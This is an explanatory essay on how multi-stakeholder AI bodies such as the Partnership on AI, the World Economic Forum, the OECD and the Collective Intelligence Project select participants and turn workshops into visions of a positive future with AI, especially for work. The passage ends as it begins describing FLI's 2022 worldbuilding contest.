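# How multi-stakeholder AI bodies define positive long-term futures and act on them

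## The bodies, their methods and the steps from vision to decision

A multi-stakeholder body is an organisation or standing group that involves several kinds of interested party in its work, such as companies, governments, trade unions, civil society organisations and academics. Several such bodies for artificial intelligence have appeared since 2016. Most of their work concerns present-day problems, such as labelling AI-made images or setting terms for public procurement. Some also ask what a good long-term future with very capable AI would look like, and what anyone should do now to make it more likely. They usually answer in a report that describes one or more desirable futures and recommends steps to governments and companies.

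A reader of the finished report learns little about whom the organisers invited, what they asked, or how the staff condensed many opinions into a few paragraphs. Those choices can shape the result as much as the participants' views about the future do.

### Who belongs, and who has the last word

The quickest way to classify a body is to ask who belongs to it and who approves its decisions. An intergovernmental body's members are states, and their delegates make its decisions, even if they consult companies and unions first. In a company consultation, the company chooses the question, listens to the responses, and makes the decision itself. Most people who join a campaign group do so because they share a position it already holds. A multi-stakeholder body brings together parties with conflicting interests, gives more than one kind of party a real part in the work, and is supposed to reach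 its position through that process.

No one controls who uses the term "multi-stakeholder", though. *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* argues that labelling a process as either multi-stakeholder or not is too crude, and that a broad range of processes have adopted the label, some of them not especially open. It also warns against assuming that every such process is captured because some are. Each process therefore needs its own assessment.

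The Partnership on AI (PAI) comes closest to the definition. Its *About Us* page describes a non-profit partnership of academic, civil society, industry and media organisations, and says it is neither a trade group nor an advocacy organisation. According to PAI's *Transparency and Governance*, its bylaws require as many board directors from companies as from non-profits. The directors approve the overall strategy but do not rule on the content of individual projects, so a founding company cannot use its seat to block a recommendation that would cost it money. Companies still have influence. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft initially supported PAI with multi-year grants, every for-profit partner makes an annual contribution, and the board must approve each new member. PAI reported more than 150 partners in a 2026 press release. It does not list governments among its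 member sectors and tries to influence them from outside.

Government ministers sat on the Global AI Council of the World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting. The Forum launched it as one of six technology councils with more than 200 members in total, and asked them to exchange policy experience, find gaps in regulation and advise its network of technology-policy centres (World Economic Forum, 2019). Microsoft's president and the head of the venture firm Sinovation Ventures co-chaired the AI council. VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches Global AI Council to address governance gaps* lists IBM, the engineering association IEEE and ministers from the United Kingdom, Colombia and the United Arab Emirates among the other members. That is a wider mix than PAI's, but the members were advising the Forum, which had organised the councils. The AI Global Alliance, launched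 in June 2023, also belongs to the Forum and is much larger. The World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* lists 603 members from more than 500 organisations.

The Expert Group on AI Futures works inside the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries. The OECD describes it as one of several groups within a network of experts, formed in 2020, that informally advises a working party on AI policy. The working party sits under a committee of national delegates, and the Council, which leads the OECD's decision-making, oversees that committee. The futures group's three co-chairs come from a university, IBM and the German government. The group is therefore multi-stakeholder in composition, but it has no authority of its own, and no government has to act on any policy recommendations its experts help to produce.

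The other three organisations are conveners, which bring people together but do not have a multi-stakeholder membership themselves. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, takes public positions of its own, which makes it closer to a campaign group, although it had a place on the Forum's council and runs exercises for outsiders. The Foresight Institute, a research non-profit, draws on outside experts for visions that it publishes itself. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) collects the views of the general public. In its *Global Dialogues*, outside organisations can submit questions, build on the data or become a "committed audience", which means promising to take the public's answers into account. CIP names OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI institute as audiences for its assemblies of 2023 and 2024. None of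 these roles includes a seat in CIP's governance. A convener can reach people whom no member organisation would have sent, but it alone has the final say over the questions.

These bodies also share people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-chairs the OECD group and helped launch the Forum's main exercise on AI and work. IBM had a founding seat on PAI's board and a place on the Forum's council, and its researcher Francesca Rossi was a co-chair at the OECD. Because of this overlap, agreement between two of the bodies is probably weaker evidence than it looks.

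### One future and five terms

People in this field take several quite different approaches to a future in which AI does most paid work, and the words for these approaches are easy to mix up.

A forecast is a claim about how likely something is, or when it will happen. *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (Russell and Susskind, 2021) cites a 2018 survey in which the median estimate of leading computer scientists was a 50% chance, within 45 years, of machines that outperform people at essentially every task. The figure is old and is used here only as an example of a forecast. It concerns what machines will be able to do. Whether employers would then give them most paid work also depends on costs, laws and what people want.

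A scenario is a coherent description of a possible future, desirable or not, that planners use to test their plans. *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive*, from the Partnership on AI (PAI), describes two scenarios for 2030. In the "Fast" one, AI and robotics advance so quickly that jobs disappear faster than new ones arise, and the gains go to the owners of assets before tax and welfare systems can adjust. In the "Slow" one, underemployment and unstable incomes spread, while the headline unemployment rate stays too low to prompt a response. The scenarios are meant to expose plans that work in only one kind of future. PAI does not treat either as a prediction, and they may still serve their purpose if 2030 turns out differently from both.

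A vision describes a future that its creators consider desirable. The Forum's exercise, which began in April 2020, drew on more than 150 people, including economists, AI experts and science-fiction writers, and produced six visions. In one, a universal basic income covers people's needs, and they find satisfaction in volunteering, exploration and other unpaid activity. In another, society decides against excessive automation and taxes it where necessary. So even a group that set out to imagine AI capable of most work could not agree that AI should do it. Events cannot refute a vision as they can prove a forecast wrong, but critics can argue that it is unachievable or that it would not be good to live in. Russell and Susskind concede that none of the six is unambiguously achievable or desirable. They also call the six both "visions" and "scenarios", and the second term may lead readers to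 assume that the six passed a plausibility test, which a vision does not need to do.

Elicitation is any structured way of gathering participants' views, such as a workshop, survey, contest or dialogue. The Forum used online workshops and interviews. Deliberation is a narrower term for processes in which participants receive information, exchange reasons and may change their minds before they give a judgement. On the future of work, the Forum's participants fell into two camps. One hoped that people would use their freedom from jobs well, and usually supported a basic income. The other saw a basic income as an admission that most people have nothing of economic value to offer, and expected people to go on earning through therapy, tutoring and other services that require a human being. A survey would only record that split. In a deliberative exercise, each camp would hear the other's reasons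 and then answer again, and their answers might change. Organisers also use the word "deliberation" loosely. CIP applies it to sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, and the shortest of these leave participants little time to learn something and reconsider.

### Five steps

However different the exercises are, one can break nearly all of them into the same five steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
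|---|---|---|
| Choose participants | A question, a list of groups with a stake in it, and a way of picking people | A particular set of people |
| Elicit views | Those people, briefing material and a format | Raw material: stories, statements, ratings, votes |
| Aggregate them | The raw material and an aggregation rule, which turns many judgements into one result | A single ranking, list or statement, with or without a record of dissent |
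| Translate them into criteria | The combined text, usually in general terms | Definitions, principles or measures that a real decision can meet or fail |
| Secure uptake | The criteria, and someone with the power to decide | Documented use in a law, a research programme, a trained model or a company's practice |

Information is lost between the vision and the decision, and the losses add up. If no participant has worked in a warehouse, a fair voting rule will not make up for the missing experience. If the organisers keep only the proposals that drew wide support, the people who write the criteria may never learn that a third of the group objected, or why.

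Authors most easily skip the step of translating a vision into criteria. In the Forum's first vision, "shared economic prosperity", AI has made the world economy ten times larger, and people everywhere share in the benefits. Russell and Susskind go straight from there to possible policies, such as a global tax regime and better insurance against unemployment. But the only number in the vision measures the size of the economy, not how the benefits are shared, so two governments could both claim to be pursuing this future while one of them let inequality rise. A usable criterion would have to specify whose income counts, whose income it is compared with, and the date by which the criterion must be met.

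Organisers do not always take the steps in order. CIP starts on uptake early by looking for a committed audience before it has any answers to show. PAI brought a starter list of draft recommendations to its July 2026 workshop on the two scenarios, so its staff and advisers had done some of the aggregating before most participants arrived. This is practical for a two-day workshop, but the origin of the list matters because a proposal that wins a vote has been compared only with the others on the list and any that participants added.

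### How PAI connects convening with results

Organisations like these often publish a "theory of change", an account of how they expect their activities to bring about the effects they want. In the Partnership on AI's (PAI's) theory of change, for example, the mission is to bring together diverse voices across sectors, disciplines and demographics so that AI advances "positive outcomes for people and society". The vision is a future in which humanity develops AI to contribute to "a more just, equitable, and prosperous world". *Co-Creating the Future of Responsible AI*, PAI's report on a 2019 meeting of more than 200 people, already listed "Envisioning a Positive Future" as one of three themes.

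The Partnership on AI's *Our Process* dates the earlier theory of change to the 2021 strategic plan. PAI would aim to hold convenings with diverse participants (including people at high risk of harm from AI), produce high-quality resources and recommendations, and report publicly on progress. These would contribute to an inclusive international PAI community, a better-informed public, new public policy, and changed practice among partners and more widely. Of the five steps, the convenings cover the choice of participants and the elicitation, the resources cover aggregation and criteria, and the new policy and changed practice are uptake.

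PAI said that it would measure its success by the three results. PAI itself produces two of these, so it could do well on both while companies carried on as before. The progress reports were meant to guard against this by demonstrating changes in practice and policy. The Partnership on AI's *How We Work* includes among its criteria for choosing subjects that partners are committed to the work, for instance with funding, and that they might adopt the recommendations. These criteria are sensible if the aim is uptake, but they also steer PAI away from subjects on which partners would rather not change what they do.

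The newer version, in the Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership* (2026), is a single sentence describing a pathway from "Discovery and Guidance" through "Scale and Impact" to the same vision. PAI has paired it with two projects. The first is a hub, which PAI plans to open to the public in spring 2027, where organisations report their actions and outcomes. The second is an annual report that is meant to assess whether those actions produce real-world results. This report addresses the gap directly, though its value will depend largely on how far its assessors can look beyond what organisations choose to report about themselves.

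### The Chatham House Rule

Many of these meetings take place under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to use the information they receive but forbids them to reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. The OECD group meets under the Rule unless it decides otherwise, and publishes summaries that don't attribute comments to anyone. PAI used the Rule for the July 2026 workshop so that people could speak candidly.

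Confidentiality lets a lobbyist concede a point, or an employee of an AI company admit to a worry, without being publicly quoted. This is very useful to a body whose purpose is to find out what opposed parties might accept.

The Chatham House Rule limits what outsiders can learn about a meeting. The Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule AEA Annual Conference 2024* (2024), a handout for an unrelated industry's conference, advises against circulating even the list of participants beyond the meeting. The Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, its public summary of the workshop, gives the number of participants as 46, with about a third from industry and most of the rest from unions or civil society. It lists the proposals that drew more support and frankly describes several disagreements. But an outsider cannot tell from it whether the support for higher taxes on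 AI-generated wealth included anyone from the companies that would pay them, or whether the resistance to government stakes in AI companies came mainly from those same companies. Those facts would affect how much the results mean. An unfaithful summary is also hard to catch, because a participant who thinks that it plays down an objection can repeat the objection in public but cannot name the others who shared it.

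The Rule does not require all of this secrecy. Organisers can publish how they chose people, the list of proposals before and after the discussion, and vote totals by sector, as long as no group is so small that a total reveals how someone voted. They can also ask participants for permission to name them. Russell and Susskind name several of the Forum's participants, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the novelist Ken Liu, without saying who favoured which vision. CIP goes furthest and plans to release its data openly. It recruits members of the public through an online panel, and they have less to lose from a published answer than a union negotiator or a company's head of policy does.

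## How participants are chosen

The members of the public on CIP's online panel and the union officials at PAI's workshop got their places in quite different ways. Organisers have four main methods, which they often combine: personal invitation, seats reserved for particular sectors, an open call, and a lottery or quota sample. The method determines who controls the list of participants and who is likely to be missing from it.

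### Personal invitation

Organisers who invite people personally control the whole list. They start with names they know, ask colleagues for more, look for gaps and send the invitations. They mostly miss people they have never heard of, and they may not notice because everyone who comes seems well qualified.

In June 2024 RAND, an American policy research non-profit, and the Long Run Institute, which supplied historical case studies, held a one-day workshop on how AI might help people flourish. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the 12 participants as senior business leaders, financiers, technologists, executive-branch staff, policy experts and two former members of Congress, one from each main party. Most were already connected to one of the hosts, for example through a place on an advisory board. Because such people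 are easier to recruit, this is a sensible way to try out a new method, as RAND was doing, but a poor way to find out what a society wants. The organisers did not claim otherwise, and they recommended that later workshops include civil society, ordinary citizens and people from marginalised communities.

Organisers can also use a list of criteria to decide whom to invite. The co-chairs of the OECD's futures group spent several months choosing its members with OECD staff. According to the OECD's announcement, they wanted variety in gender, geography, subject, technical or policy experience, and position in current debates about AI. Organisers can easily overlook the last criterion, and without it they can end up with people from many countries who all share the same views.

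The group had 54 experts from at least 21 countries when it first met in July 2023. About a third were women, and the OECD said it would try to raise that share. The attendance list includes senior staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and people from the AI Now Institute and Access Now, two organisations that often criticise such companies. It includes nobody from a trade union and nobody from an institution in Africa or Latin America. Some of those present warned against a world in which the OECD sets standards that developing countries have to accept.

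Sometimes the people who design a workshop have no say in who attends. Staff of the World Economic Forum and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI asked two outside designers to plan an online event on positive AI futures for about 90 economists, technologists, science-fiction writers and academics. One of the designers recounts in Techdirt's *How We Created A Virtual Workshop* that the event was two weeks away and the invitations had already gone out. He thought the event was a great success, but the designers had to write questions to suit the guests, when they might have preferred to choose the questions first and then invite people who could answer them.

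### Seats by sector

Organisers can instead decide which interests need places and how many each should have. They may then choose the individuals themselves or let each government or organisation send its own. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, 30 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominate a representative to the report's expert advisory panel. In July 2025 the notice still listed Australia's place as awaiting a nomination. The main attraction of nominated seats is that only the government or organisation concerned can fill them, so nobody else can choose a more convenient person.

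For its project on the economic future, the Partnership on AI (PAI) first announced a steering committee of 19 people, which it describes as leaders from labour, civil society and industry alongside academic experts. Four work for AI developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI) and three for unions or a union federation's institute. Three come from the World Bank and United Nations bodies, and two from African research institutes. The committee and invited guests met at the project's workshop in July 2026.

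Seat-based selection tends to miss people whom no organisation represents, such as freelance translators, warehouse workers without a union, and people who look after a relative at home. All 19 committee members are professors, executives or other senior staff. A union's general secretary has a mandate from the union's members, which an invited expert lacks, but it does not cover workers outside the union.

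The number of seats a group holds is also an imperfect guide to its influence. A company economist may have unpublished data on how customers use AI, and colleagues to help analyse it, while a union official may have to cover every industry in which the union has members.

### Open calls

In an open call, organisers publish a question and let people outside their own circle respond with a comment, an essay or a contest entry. The respondents select themselves. The organisers still control the question's wording, the language and the deadline, and in a contest they or their judges pick the winners.

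The OECD planned to involve the public alongside its invited group, through consultations on draft reports and open online discussions. Its co-chairs called this "a virtual seat at the table". That overstates the public's role, because commenters can contribute to the experts' discussions but have no part in deciding what the group does with their comments.

A competition can bring work by younger or less well-known people to a group that would not have invited them. Existential Hope, a project of the Foresight Institute, ran a competition for scenarios of a good future with AI, and RAND staff adapted one of the winning scenarios for their workshop. But the entrants were early-career professionals who already worked in AI, according to Lempert and colleagues. The competition therefore widened the range of ages more than the range of occupations.

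Open calls miss people who never hear about them, do not write well in the required language, or cannot spare an unpaid evening. They attract people with strong opinions and organisations with staff to write responses. If a consultation receives 800 comments in favour of a proposal and 200 against, the organisers therefore learn very little about how much the public supports it. They may still learn of an objection that no one on the expert group had thought of.

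### Lotteries and quotas

Sortition means choosing participants by lottery, usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population. The organisers set the quotas and send invitations to people or households picked at random. Those who are willing reply with details such as their age, sex and education, and the organisers then draw names by lot within each quota.

Suppose the organisers want a panel of 50 from a country in which half of adults have a degree. They send 10,000 invitations, half of them to degree-holders. Degree-holders reply at a rate of 5% and other people at 2%, which yields 250 volunteers with a degree and 100 without. If they drew 50 names at random from all 350 volunteers, they would get about 36 degree-holders. They instead draw 25 from each group, so that the panel matches the country on education.

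The panel's members may still care about AI more than most people do. Suppose that one adult in five is keenly interested in the subject, both among people with a degree and among those without. Of the 5,000 invited people with a degree, the 1,000 enthusiasts reply at 17% and the other 4,000 at 2%, which gives 170 and 80 volunteers. Of the 5,000 without a degree, the rates are 6% and 1%, which gives 60 and 40. The totals are still 250 and 100, but enthusiasts now make up 68% of the volunteers with a degree and 60% of those without. The two draws of 25 will therefore select, on average, 17 and 15 enthusiasts, or 32 on a panel of 50, when a true cross-section would have 10.

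Quotas correct only for what the organisers measure. If the reply form asked about interest in AI, the organisers could add a quota for it, but the panel might still have too few people who distrust official letters or who cannot leave a sick parent for a weekend. Payment and childcare may help more, because they can bring in some people who would not otherwise volunteer.

CIP's Global Dialogues use quotas but don't draw participants by lottery from the whole population. CIP recruits through Prolific, a company with a pool of people who have signed up for online studies. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a promotional case study on Prolific's website, reports that each round has about 1,000 participants from more than 70 countries. If 8.5% of the world's people live in Southeast Asia, then 8.5% of the sample, or 85 people, should come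 from there. Where Prolific has plenty of participants, it also balances the sample by sex and country. Where participants are harder to reach, it opens the study to anyone in the region, first come, first served, so a single well-connected country could take most of a region's places.

The Collective Intelligence Project calls this a "stratified representative sample". It represents the world's regions in the right proportions, which few other exercises attempt. But people who have never joined an online panel cannot be selected, and participants must have an internet connection and know one of seven languages. In the early rounds, about half of them said they used AI daily by choice. It is unclear how much this reflects the habits of people who take online studies rather than those of the general population.

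Quotas also don't determine who sets the agenda. We, the Internet, an international citizens' dialogue, made a particular effort to recruit minorities and people without an internet connection. According to Participedia, the dialogue's advisory board chose the main topics and provided money and other support. The board included Google, Facebook, UNESCO and the World Economic Forum.

### Five groups compared

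The table sets out whom the organisers of five exercises brought together, with the hosts and the funding that they disclosed.

| Exercise | People | Method | Who took part | Hosts and disclosed funding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND workshop, June 2024 | 12 | Invitation, mostly of people with ties to the hosts | Business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff, policy experts, two former members of Congress | RAND and the Long Run Institute; money from RAND's Pardee Center, which a private gift established | Lempert and colleagues |
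| PAI workshop, July 2026 | 46 | Steering committee and invited guests | About a third from industry; most others from unions or civil society; several from multilateral and development institutions | PAI and the Windfall Trust; the Heising-Simons Foundation supports the wider project | Partnership on AI |
| World Economic Forum exercise, from April 2020 | More than 150 over several events | Invitation | Economists, AI experts, science-fiction writers and others | World Economic Forum | Russell and Susskind |
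| OECD futures group, July 2023 | 54 | Invitation against diversity criteria | Governments, companies, universities, civil society; at least 21 countries | OECD | OECD |
| CIP Global Dialogues, 2025 | About 1,000 a round | Regional quotas within an online panel | Members of the public in more than 70 countries | CIP, with Prolific and the discussion platform Remesh as suppliers | Banks |

An organiser with a fixed budget usually has to choose between hearing a little from many people and a lot from a few. A session of CIP's Global Dialogues takes about 30 minutes, and its sample can show whether people in different regions tend to give different answers. RAND's participants had seven hours together, including lunch, and could examine how a proposal would fare in Congress, but a group of twelve people with ties to the hosts cannot show how common any opinion is.

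The World Economic Forum's *Positive AI Economic Futures* (2021) describes its participants as "thought leaders" from a variety of fields. However varied the fields were, that description excludes most of the people whose jobs the exercise was about, which a reader couldn't learn from the total number of participants.

Disclosed funding helps readers judge a process, though it does not prove that the funder influenced the result. PAI has other sources of funding besides technology companies. MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI* puts the foundation's support for PAI at $2.6 million since 2017, for general operating costs and events. A host can influence a process more than a donor who is not involved in it. The Windfall Trust helped to convene PAI's workshop and developed the scenarios with PAI, so the same two organisations helped determine both who attended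 and what they discussed.

### Who should count

Many people believe it is only fair that those affected by a decision have a say in it. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, add a practical reason. Affected people know things that others do not, and a project that leaves out their knowledge relies only on technocratic or elite perspectives. But very capable AI might affect everyone, so organisers have to decide who stands to gain or lose most, and they may have to do so before hearing from any of those people.

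The case for choosing experts is that a vision should take account of what machines could plausibly do and what policies would cost. Participants in a worldwide citizens' dialogue felt that they did not understand AI well enough for an informed discussion, according to an account published by the Internet Governance Forum. They asked for more citizens' dialogues on the subject and did not propose leaving it to specialists. That was reasonable, because knowing how a model works does not qualify anyone to decide how much paid work people should do. Experts also disagree with one another. Members of the OECD group differed over whether artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people across most tasks, was a realistic prospect, and over how much attention it deserved compared with present harms.

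People with the power to act have a weaker moral claim to be present, but an exercise without them may produce a document that no one uses. The Partnership on AI argues that recommendations need both the people who build AI and those who represent the workers it affects, and notes that the two groups rarely meet. However, participants with power may narrow the discussion to what they already find acceptable. A union official may also speak less freely if the company that employs the union's members is taking part.

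One way to deal with this is to involve the groups at different times. The Centre for Technomoral Futures at the University of Edinburgh planned three workshops for early 2023 that centred on diverse and underrepresented perspectives. Policymakers and leading figures in AI would then respond to the ideas, according to the Scottish AI Summit's *AI for the Next Generation*. This order lets the people with the least influence describe the future they want before anyone tells them it is unrealistic.

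### People not yet born

Many of the people who will live in a long-term future do not exist yet. They cannot reply to an invitation or join a union, so a proxy has to speak for them. Union members can complain about an official who misrepresents them or vote for someone else, but people born in 2090 cannot do either to a person who claimed to speak for them in 2026.

Some organisers ask participants to play characters who live in an imagined future. According to Techdirt, each participant in the online workshop for the World Economic Forum and the Berkeley centre was given a persona and discussed in character what they owed to society and whether they could find meaning in that world. This kind of exercise can help people notice problems they would otherwise miss, such as how it would feel to grow up without ever expecting to have a job. But the character's opinions come from the person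 playing it, so an economist playing a teenager from 2070 is likely to give the teenager an economist's interest in incentives.

Another approach is to include people who study the long term. The OECD group had members from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Such members can make sure that discussions cover disasters from which later generations could not recover. However, they attended as experts and have no special knowledge of what later generations will enjoy or believe.

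A proxy can speak more reliably about things that people will need almost whatever they come to value, such as a habitable planet and the ability to undo their ancestors' mistakes. A proxy would find it much harder to say whether people in 2090 would prefer a basic income or a guaranteed job, a question on which even the Forum's participants could not agree.

If humanity lasts, future people may greatly outnumber those alive now. A proxy who could cast a vote for each of them would win every dispute, and could in principle justify almost any sacrifice by today's workers. But giving future people no weight seems just as hard to defend if decisions made now could ruin their lives. A modest compromise is to let the proxy raise objections that the group must answer in writing, but not vote. Later readers could then at least see which objections the group considered and why it rejected them.

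### Workers and the Global South

Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026), an account of its partner forum in Geneva, acknowledges that meetings on AI, including its own, are often prohibitive in practice for civil society and for participants from the Global South. They tend to take place in expensive cities that are hard to reach, such as Geneva and Washington, where PAI held its workshop later that month. PAI gives no figures for how many people the cost keeps away, but it has little reason to invent a criticism of its own events.

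Leaving out people from outside rich countries can change the result. In PAI's work on scenarios, people's optimism about AI depended heavily on their country's economic growth. They often saw AI as a chance to restart growth where it had stalled, but mostly as a risk in more established labour markets. Organisers who drew participants only from rich countries could easily assume that people everywhere see AI mostly as a risk.

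Organisers can include distant participants without requiring them to travel. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists several designs for public involvement. In a distributed dialogue, partners in many places hold local discussions within a common framework, and a global report combines the results. In a global assembly, a core group chosen by sortition works alongside self-organised community assemblies. Both designs would reach people who could not attend a conference in Geneva, although local hosts' habits and contacts would influence who is chosen.

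Workers often lack influence as well as access. The Partnership on AI reports that they rarely have a real say in how their employers introduce AI. It mentions two exceptions: a writers' guild that negotiated protections through collective bargaining, and an oversight committee in European banking that now reviews job cuts caused by AI before they take effect. Both processes were a formal part of the employer's decisions, unlike participation in a workshop.

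Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) says that efforts to make AI more transparent largely leave out its effects on workers, and that workers should be a topic of that work, an audience for it and participants in it. A 2022 PAI study drew on interviews with frontline workers in India and Sub-Saharan Africa, and OpenAI cited it in the safety document for GPT-4. Interviews can reach people who would never get to a conference, but the researchers still decide what to ask and which answers to report.

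### Taking part without power

Critics worry that organisers can make a decision look legitimate by inviting people who have no real chance to change it. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this "participation-washing" and describes three forms of participation. In participation as work, people label images or produce click data that companies use to train models, often without knowing they are contributing. In participation as consultation, organisers ask for opinions in short, separate events, then design something on their own for the people they asked. Participation as justice requires people to design together in a long-term, mutually beneficial relationship.

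By this standard, most exercises on the future of AI are consultations. RAND's participants met for a day, and CIP's for half an hour. Members of PAI's steering committee serve longer and keep advising during the drafting of recommendations, but PAI writes the drafts. Sloane and colleagues accept some consultation, but they ask organisers to design it for its context and to check that they are getting the right information from the right people. They also ask for consent and compensation where participation amounts to work.

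Birhane and colleagues place the criticism in a longer history. In the 1920s the British Empire governed parts of Africa through local chiefs, and used their involvement to make colonial rule look legitimate. In the 1970s and 1980s, large American companies involved office workers in designing new technology because this produced better products at lower cost, whether or not the workers benefited. Birhane and colleagues also quote Sherry Arnstein, who ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder by how much power people gained. She wrote that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) connects her ladder with the three forms described by Sloane and colleagues.

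*Power to the People?* was written by six Google or DeepMind employees and one DeepMind intern. They were in a position to know how companies use participation, and may also have had a reason to want it to continue. One of them, William Isaac, now sits on PAI's steering committee.

The critics want participation to grow, with clearer standards for who benefits, how long it lasts and how much power it gives. People who reply to them usually make a similar point, that a narrower process would be worse. The Collective Intelligence Project points out that decisions about AI otherwise fall to a small fraction of the people they affect, which it calls a recipe for blind spots. In the MacArthur Foundation's article on PAI, Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS blames some of the harm done by social media, including harassment and the spread of falsehoods, on the failure to involve civil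 society early.

This reply is convincing about information, because a company that asks 1,000 people about a plan will probably discover problems it would otherwise have missed. It is less convincing about legitimacy, because the company can ignore every answer and still tell a regulator that it consulted the public. Organisers could make that harder by stating beforehand which decisions participants can change and reporting afterwards which ones they did change. Members of a standing body also have leverage that a half-hour panellist lacks, because they can leave publicly, as Access Now left PAI in 2020, and people will ask why.

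## How workshops and contests describe desirable futures

Most people find it easier to say what could go wrong with AI than to describe a future they would want to live in. Organisers therefore usually write a prompt, set some assumptions about the future, and ask small groups to draft parts of it. They then merge the drafts into one vision or publish several.

Fixed assumptions make the drafts comparable. If one group imagines slightly better chatbots in 2030 and another imagines machines running the economy in 2100, they will have little to discuss. But participants cannot easily dispute the organisers' assumptions, so part of any finished vision comes from the organisers.

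### The Forum's workshops

The World Economic Forum's project Positive AI Economic Futures started from the hypothesis that AI will one day be capable of most present-day work, including all routine physical and mental labour (Russell and Bouée, 2020, *The secret to designing a positive future with AI*). Charles-Edouard Bouée, an adviser at the consultancy Roland Berger, launched the project with Stuart Russell. Policymakers took part alongside economists, AI experts and science-fiction writers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid for the project, according to *Professor Stuart Russell and Caroline Jeanmaire Organize Virtual Workshop*, published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

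The workshop that two outside designers planned at two weeks' notice took place online in December 2020. Techdirt describes its five exercises. Small groups first listed what might become abundant in a future with advanced AI and what might become scarce as a result, much as the internet made information abundant and attention scarce. They then chose what society should try to improve and how to measure it. Each group showed its list to another group, which looked for ways it could go wrong, because a society that pursues a few measures can easily neglect everything else. For instance, a group that chose free time as a measure might have learned that people who had lost their jobs would score well on it.

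In the third exercise, each group told a story in four news headlines. The headlines reported a serious obstacle to the good future, a development that might overcome it, resistance to that development, and finally evidence that society had overcome the obstacle. Next, the groups described the institutions and social movements of their world. Halfway through, the organisers announced an earthquake with millions of casualties, and the groups had to work out how well those institutions would cope. In the last exercise, participants played individuals living in the world they had built.

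The exercises led people from general ideas to particular institutions and lives, and the setbacks made the stories less bland. But the Forum had asked for a positive future in advance, which the designers knew was a risk. In ordinary scenario planning, participants start with the forces behind change and follow them wherever they lead. Here the last headline always reported success, so a group could identify a serious obstacle but could not conclude that nobody would overcome it.

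### Six visions of work

The final report came out in November 2021. The table combines Russell and Susskind's account with the obstacles and further policies in the World Economic Forum's report.

| Vision | What the future looks like | Main obstacle | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared economic prosperity | AI has made the world economy ten times larger, and people everywhere share the gains | Human skills may lose so much value that a few billionaires own all the significant assets | A global tax regime, better unemployment insurance, redistribution |
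| Realigned companies | Large companies develop AI that benefits humanity, without excessive economic or political power | Digital technology helps a few "superstar" companies to gather wealth and power | Changes to company ownership, updated antitrust law |
| Flexible labour markets | People adapt and find work in newly created professions | Those most likely to lose their jobs are often the least able to take up new ones | Education, retraining later in life, better safety nets during retraining |
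| Human-centric AI | Society decides against excessive automation, and machines assist workers without replacing them | Present taxes favour automation | Taxes on automation where necessary, rewards for technology that complements workers |
| Fulfilling jobs | Machines do dangerous and boring tasks, and people do safer, more enjoyable work | AI could make jobs worse through surveillance and aggressive targets | Stronger unions, more worker involvement on company boards, protection of working conditions |
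| Civic empowerment and human flourishing | People have less need to work and find well-being in unpaid activities | Some may find life without work meaningless, and access to meaningful activities may be unequal | A universal basic income, perhaps with conditions such as required education, and support for social engagement |

The visions differ most over paid work, which also divided the participants into two camps. Those who welcomed an end to traditional work acknowledged that schools hardly prepare anyone to plan a life free of economic constraints. Those who regarded a basic income as an admission of failure faced a similar difficulty, because jobs such as therapy and life coaching would create real value only if people became much better at them, and neither schools nor scientists know much about how to achieve that. Russell and Susskind conclude that both futures would require a radical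 change in education and science. They do not say how many participants were in each camp.

Suppose a call centre has 1,000 workers and new software could replace 900 of them. A government pursuing Human-centric AI would tax the software, or reward companies for tools that help the workers, so that most of them kept their jobs. Under Civic empowerment, it would let the software replace the 900 workers and pay them a basic income. Under Flexible labour markets, it would let the software replace them and retrain them for new jobs. A government could make different choices in different industries, but it could not make all three choices for the same 900 workers.

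The taxes can conflict too. The better an automation tax works, the less money it raises, because employers who keep their workers do not pay it. That would be a problem for a government that relied on the tax to fund a basic income. But the Realigned companies vision is compatible with the other five, and the redistribution in Shared economic prosperity could pay for the basic income in Civic empowerment.

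Flexible labour markets and Fulfilling jobs are also hard to reconcile with the project's starting hypothesis. If machines can do the great majority of work, most of the new jobs must be ones that only people can do or that customers prefer people to do. Human-centric AI avoids this difficulty, because a society can decline to use a machine that works well. In the Forum's fuller description of Civic empowerment, there is no money and everything is free, yet the most popular policy for reaching that future is a basic income, which nobody could spend there. The income would presumably be paid only during the transition.

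The Forum kept these disagreements visible by publishing six visions. To write a single vision, the staff would have had to take a side or find wording vague enough to satisfy everyone. But with six, a minister can pick the one that suits policies she already supports.

### The worldbuilding contest

Worldbuilding means constructing a detailed and consistent imagined world, with a timeline, institutions and daily life, as novelists and film-makers do for their stories. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran a worldbuilding contest for visions of a plausible and desirable future with AI. FLI's *Worldbuilding competition* reports totals of 144 teams, 352 people and 44 countries, with 20 finalists. Wagner's *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest* reports about 150 entries.

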